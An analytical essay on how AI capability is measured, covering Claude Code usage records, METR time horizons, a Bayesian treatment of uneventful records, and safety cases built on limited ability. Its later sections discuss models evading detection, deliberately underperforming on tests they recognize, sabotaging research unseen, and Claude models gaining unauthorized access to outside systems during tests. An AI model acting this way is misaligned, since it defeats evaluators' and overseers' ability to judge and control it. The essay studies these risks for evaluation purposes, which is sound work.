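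Even real successes are useful only to someone who can recognize them. If a model writes 256 computer-checkable proofs and one is valid, a proof checker will find it and people can use it. But one correct diagnosis among 256 doesn't help a patient unless a doctor can pick it out.

Two models with the same score on single tries can differ in how dependable they are and in how many questions they can solve given more tries. Suppose that both answer 97% of questions correctly on one try. Model A always fails on the same 3% of questions, while model B has a 3% chance of failing on each try, whatever the question. If a tester asks every question ten times, A gets 97% of them right every time, but B does so for only about 74% (0.97¹⁰). If one success in ten tries is enough, B solves nearly every question, while A still solves 97%.

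Training can improve a model's success on a single try while reducing its success over many tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised a model's single-try success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model was more reliable but tried fewer different approaches. Zhang and colleagues' mixture of two models kept more of this variety. It solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, but scored slightly lower on single tries. The mixture also had to run both models for every token, so the comparison would have been less favourable to it with equal computation.

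The best way to measure a model's performance depends on what the model might be used for. Someone who wants to know whether a model could ever help to make a weapon should look at its best result in many tries, because a determined user can keep trying. But a model that runs a process unattended needs to succeed every time. If the process has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

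## What records of everyday AI use show, and when an AI is wrongly judged weak

Companies that sell AI models have records of millions of real tasks, far more than any tester could set. But users choose those tasks and decide how much of the work to leave to the model, so the records show exercised capacity. How much they reveal about latent capacity depends on how much users demand of the model.

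### How long Claude works without a person

Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A user types a request, and the model, Claude, reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic calls this a turn. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn stayed near 45 seconds over several months. But the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, the 99.9th percentile, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

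The rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models along the way. If better models had been the only cause, the longest turns should have jumped in length at each release. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the tool itself was improving. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

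The inference is reasonable if only the users changed. If the same model worked for 25 minutes in one week and 30 minutes a month later, it could presumably have worked for 30 minutes in the first week too. But Anthropic says it improves Claude Code daily, and a better scaffold can add capacity as well as draw out what the model already had. The smoothness of the trend is also weak evidence that new models played a small part, because a sudden improvement will look gradual in the records if users move to a new model over several weeks.

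A long turn may not be a successful one either. When users interrupted Claude, 17% of the time it was because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's records of its own staff's use of Claude are more helpful because they include an estimate of success. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff were giving Claude more freedom and getting better results, but the models also improved during those months, so we can't tell from these figures whether staff were making more use of an existing ability or the ability itself had grown.

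The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which shows how much such a record depends on who is using the tool. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers took as many turns as everyone else but never one longer than 45 minutes, the share of turns above 45 minutes would have halved, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The 99.9th percentile would then have dropped without any change in the model or existing users' habits. The newsletter Latent Space reports that turn lengths recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. If the new model caused the recovery, turn length depends on the model more than the smooth rise in autumn suggested.

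The reasons for stopping are more informative than the lengths. When Claude stopped to consult the user, it most often offered a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It needed a password or other access in 12% of cases and asked for approval in 11%. None of these reasons shows that Claude had reached its limit, so a turn that ends for one of them, like the pump in the cellar, gives only a lower bound on ability. Some interruptions by users do point to a limit, since 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected a mistake.

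Users also relax their control over time. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to be watching the work instead of approving each step. This fits the idea that the need for permission was limiting what Claude did. But people who got poor results probably gave up before their 750th session, so the remaining users may be those whose tasks suited Claude from the start.

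### Five hours and 42 minutes

Anthropic compares its records with a well-known test by METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test's measure, the 50% time horizon. The researchers timed people on a range of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and estimated how long the tasks that a model completes half the time take people. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. When Anthropic made the comparison, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh as long. But the time horizon measures how long people take, while a turn's length measures how long the model works, so the ratio doesn't show that users were getting a seventh of what the model could do.

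The two figures can't be compared directly, because METR's is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time Claude actually spent. According to METR's (2026) note on the limits of the method, models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains 42 × 7 = 294 minutes of human work, which is almost exactly METR's figure. If it works 20 times as fast, the turn contains 14 hours of human work. The apparent gap could therefore be large, absent or reversed, depending on how fast Claude works, which neither figure measures.

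The conditions also differ. METR's tasks are self-contained, nobody interrupts the model, and mistakes have no consequences outside the test, while Claude Code users have real projects to protect. A 50% chance of success is also too low for much of their work. According to METR's note, some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. A user who doesn't give the model a five-hour task because it would fail half the time may be judging it correctly.

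METR's figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One reason is that the test had few tasks hard enough for the model. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. The figure also applies mainly to software and research. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

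Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but thinks that together they suggest users give models less freedom than the models can handle. This may well be true, but the evidence for it is the change in users' behaviour over time, and the comparison with METR adds very little.

### The same tool in different hands

A better way to look for unused ability is to compare people who use the same tool at the same time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

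Much of this difference comes from the work that experts bring. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of task, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that makes about 1.4 times as many actions (1.09⁴), compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures. For words of output, the same comparison reduces the ratio from 5.3 to about 1.6.

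The remaining difference could be ability that novices fail to draw out, or ability that experts supply. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. By the standard Greenblatt and colleagues apply to prompts, some of the skill in that session belongs to the accountant.

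Planning is the area where the records reveal least about Claude's limits. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made most of the plans, compared with about 8 when the user controlled the details, though the projects in those sessions may have been easier to hand over. If users kept the planning for themselves, a model that could plan a month of work would leave much the same record as one that could plan only an afternoon.

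The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Models have the most freedom in these sessions, so records of interactive use probably understate even the autonomy models already exercise.

### What models could speed up and what people use them for

A second kind of study compares the tasks in people's jobs with those that appear in the records. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published such a comparison for about 800 occupations. For computer and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while the observed use of Claude covered 33%. Both numbers need a closer look before the difference of 61 percentage points can be read as unused ability.

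The 94% comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if this would require additional software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory averaged these scores, giving more weight to tasks that take up more working time and to occupations that employ more people. Because the 94% is an average score rather than a count of tasks, it could mean, for example, that 88% of the work scored 1 and the other 12% scored 0.5.

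The ratings are judgments about the technology of early 2023. Models have improved a lot since then, so the ratings are probably too low for some tasks. About 3% of the Claude use in Anthropic's records was for tasks rated 0. Other ratings may be too high, because nobody had checked each high rating by giving the task to a model. A model that halves the time a programmer needs for a job may still be unable to do it alone.

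The 33% is a weighted score too. A task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if Claude does the work automatically and half weight if a person and Claude do it together. A score of 33% could therefore mean that Claude does 33% of the work automatically, or that it assists people with 66% of it. In the second case, more than half of the apparent gap would come from giving assisted work half weight.

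The measure also counts only use of Claude, so a task that a programmer does with another company's model adds nothing to the 33%. Tasks that appear too rarely count as zero, so 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage. Real use of AI in computer and mathematical work was therefore presumably higher than 33%, though the study can't show by how much.

Some of the remaining gap is unused ability. Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score to authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a model could speed this up, but they never saw Claude doing it. The law, the pharmacy's software or the need for a person to check the result may prevent it. But Massenkoff and McCrory also list the limits of models among the reasons why use falls short. The ratings can't distinguish a task that people aren't allowed to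 give to a model from one that they tried to give it and then took back, so they can't show that the whole gap is hidden ability.

### "It has done nothing impressive, so it is weak"

People make the opposite mistake when they look at a modest record and conclude that a model can't do much. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The system has done nothing impressive.
2. It has had tasks that called for impressive work.
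3. A strong system would have used its full ability on them.
4. Somebody would have noticed the result.

If all four are true, the system is probably weak. In everyday use, though, people usually check only whether they have seen anything impressive, and assume the rest are true.

Everyday use often doesn't require impressive work. Half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds, and a much weaker model could probably handle most of them. Even on a hard task, the user may interrupt, withhold access or write a poor prompt. The system might also hold back for reasons of its own, as people can with two-way powers, which they can choose to use or not.

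A published summary of AI use could omit the cases that would refute the claim that a model is weak. To protect privacy, Anthropic's study of autonomy grouped similar actions and dropped any group with too few actions or customers. The company notes that tasks only a few customers perform therefore don't appear in the results. The most remarkable uses of a model are likely to be rare, so they may be among those left out.

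Suppose a strong system has a 25% chance of getting a hard enough task in a given period, a 50% chance of using its full ability on that task, and a 40% chance that somebody notices. The chance of a visible success is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the strong system has a quiet record, as a weak system always would.

Suppose also that an observer thinks at first that there is a 30% chance that the system is strong. After a quiet record,

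probability of strong = (0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 1) = 29%

The record has changed almost nothing. Now suppose that a tester gives the system one hard task, which strong systems fail 20% of the time and weak ones 90% of the time. If the system fails,

probability of strong = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 9%

One failure on a suitable task lowered the probability by 21 percentage points, while the quiet record lowered it by 1 point. The table shows three variations.

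| Evidence | Likelihood if strong | Likelihood if weak | Probability of strong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet record, mostly easy tasks | 95% | 100% | 29% |
| Quiet record, many hard tasks | 10% | 100% | 4% |
| Failure on one hard task | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| Failure on one hard task with poor elicitation | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| Success on one hard task | 80% | 10% | 77% |

A quiet record can be excellent evidence of weakness if the system has had many hard tasks and a strong system would very likely have succeeded publicly at one of them. For example, if thousands of skilled people have spent a year trying to get a model to do something valuable and have published every attempt, their failure is strong evidence that the model can't do it. But a failed test is little evidence of weakness if the tester elicited the model's abilities so poorly that a strong model would probably have failed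 too.

A long quiet record usually doesn't make up for a lack of tests, because the months are rarely independent. If users give a system only easy work in the first month because that is all they have, they will probably do the same in later months, which then repeat the same observation. If the months were independent and the figure of 95% applied to each, 29 quiet months would be about as informative as the one failed task, because 0.95²⁹ is about 0.23 and the failed task is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, times as likely for a strong system as for a weak one.

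### From an untested system to hidden power

The same calculation also counts against treating a lack of tests as a sign of strength. A quiet record lowered the probability that the system was strong from 30% to 29%, so it gives no reason to conclude that the system is probably hiding great abilities. At most, a lack of tests leaves the starting estimate roughly unchanged.

That estimate then matters a great deal, so it needs its own evidence. For an AI model, this could include the results of closely related models, the amount of computation used in training, or the trend across earlier versions. If all of these suggest that a model is ordinary, it probably is, even if nobody has tested it.

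A clean record could be a sign of strength if weak systems are more likely to be caught misbehaving. Suppose an observer has reason to think a system would misbehave if it could avoid detection. A strong system might do so unnoticed, while a weak one would sometimes be clumsy and get caught. If the observer starts with a 30% probability that the system is strong, and strong systems keep a clean record 95% of the time and weak ones only 70%, a clean record raises that probability to 37%. This result depends entirely on the assumptions that the system would misbehave if it could avoid detection and that clumsy attempts come to light. The clean record supports neither assumption, so anyone who relies on the result needs separate evidence for both.

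Precautions can be worthwhile even when a system is probably weak. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the system is strong, while a weak system would do no damage. At a 29% chance that the system is strong, the expected damage without the safeguard is $29 million, and at 9% it is $9 million. Both figures far exceed the cost of the safeguard. People who want more precautions sometimes exaggerate what an idle system can do, when they could simply point out that an unneeded safeguard would cost much less than the damage a needed one would prevent.

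### A safety case that depends on limited ability

The difference between a weak model and an untested one matters most when people think a model is safe because it seems weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that the report covers the period up to 15 July and that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do something harmful without being caught. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

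Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They said the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

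If a model is considered safe because it can't do much damage, underestimating its ability somewhat removes the main reason for calling it safe, though the same error may do no harm if good safeguards keep the model safe. A safety argument based on limited ability therefore needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and an uneventful record gives only a lower bound.

METR gave some weight to Claude Opus 4.6's uneventful record in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It would have been less confident in its conclusions if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities. This is reasonable for abilities that the public wants. Many users would like a model to do a month of programming by itself, and if it could, some of them would probably have found out and said so publicly. But hardly anyone asks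 a model to sabotage its developer's research without leaving traces, so weeks of ordinary use barely test that ability.

A record also has to be complete enough to show that nothing notable happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The company's first search of its records had missed one of them.

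To get an upper bound, testers need tasks that the model fails even with good elicitation, and these are becoming hard to find. METR (2026) sought a quick upper bound for Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered by the August report, by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a bound without developing more hard tasks. Even if the model had failed all 38, the rule of 3 ÷ n would have put the upper bound on its success rate at about 8% for tasks like these.

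METR found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and, on an open-ended research task, chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier AI research projects that take several weeks. But a model that is too unreliable for such projects can still be capable of a harmful act that takes an afternoon. Testers therefore need to identify the abilities that a particular kind of harm would require and test those abilities separately.

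When models pass most of the available tests, evaluators have to rely more on judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February. The models had passed most of the autonomy tests, so the judgment about their capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days, during which it could read the model's reasoning.

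A failure shows a lack of ability only if the model was trying. A tester who can read the model's reasoning has a better chance of seeing whether it misunderstood the task, lacked the skill or gave up on purpose. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Anthropic's August report also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that can tell a test from real work could do worse on the test, so testers should also try training the model to show the ability, as with the password-locked models, and see whether its score jumps.

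Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access to the company's data than the October review, but Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public version so that competitors wouldn't see it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

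A safety margin measured today shrinks as models improve. Suppose testers find that a model would have to handle tasks four times as long as it can now to be dangerous. METR's note on time horizons gives a long-run doubling time of six or seven months, at which rate later models would use up this margin in 12 to 14 months. But the same note reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper, doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, the margin would last seven months.

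By November 2026, METR was describing the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, in the title of a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By the time METR published its October review of those models, it had evaluated their successor, Mythos 5.1.
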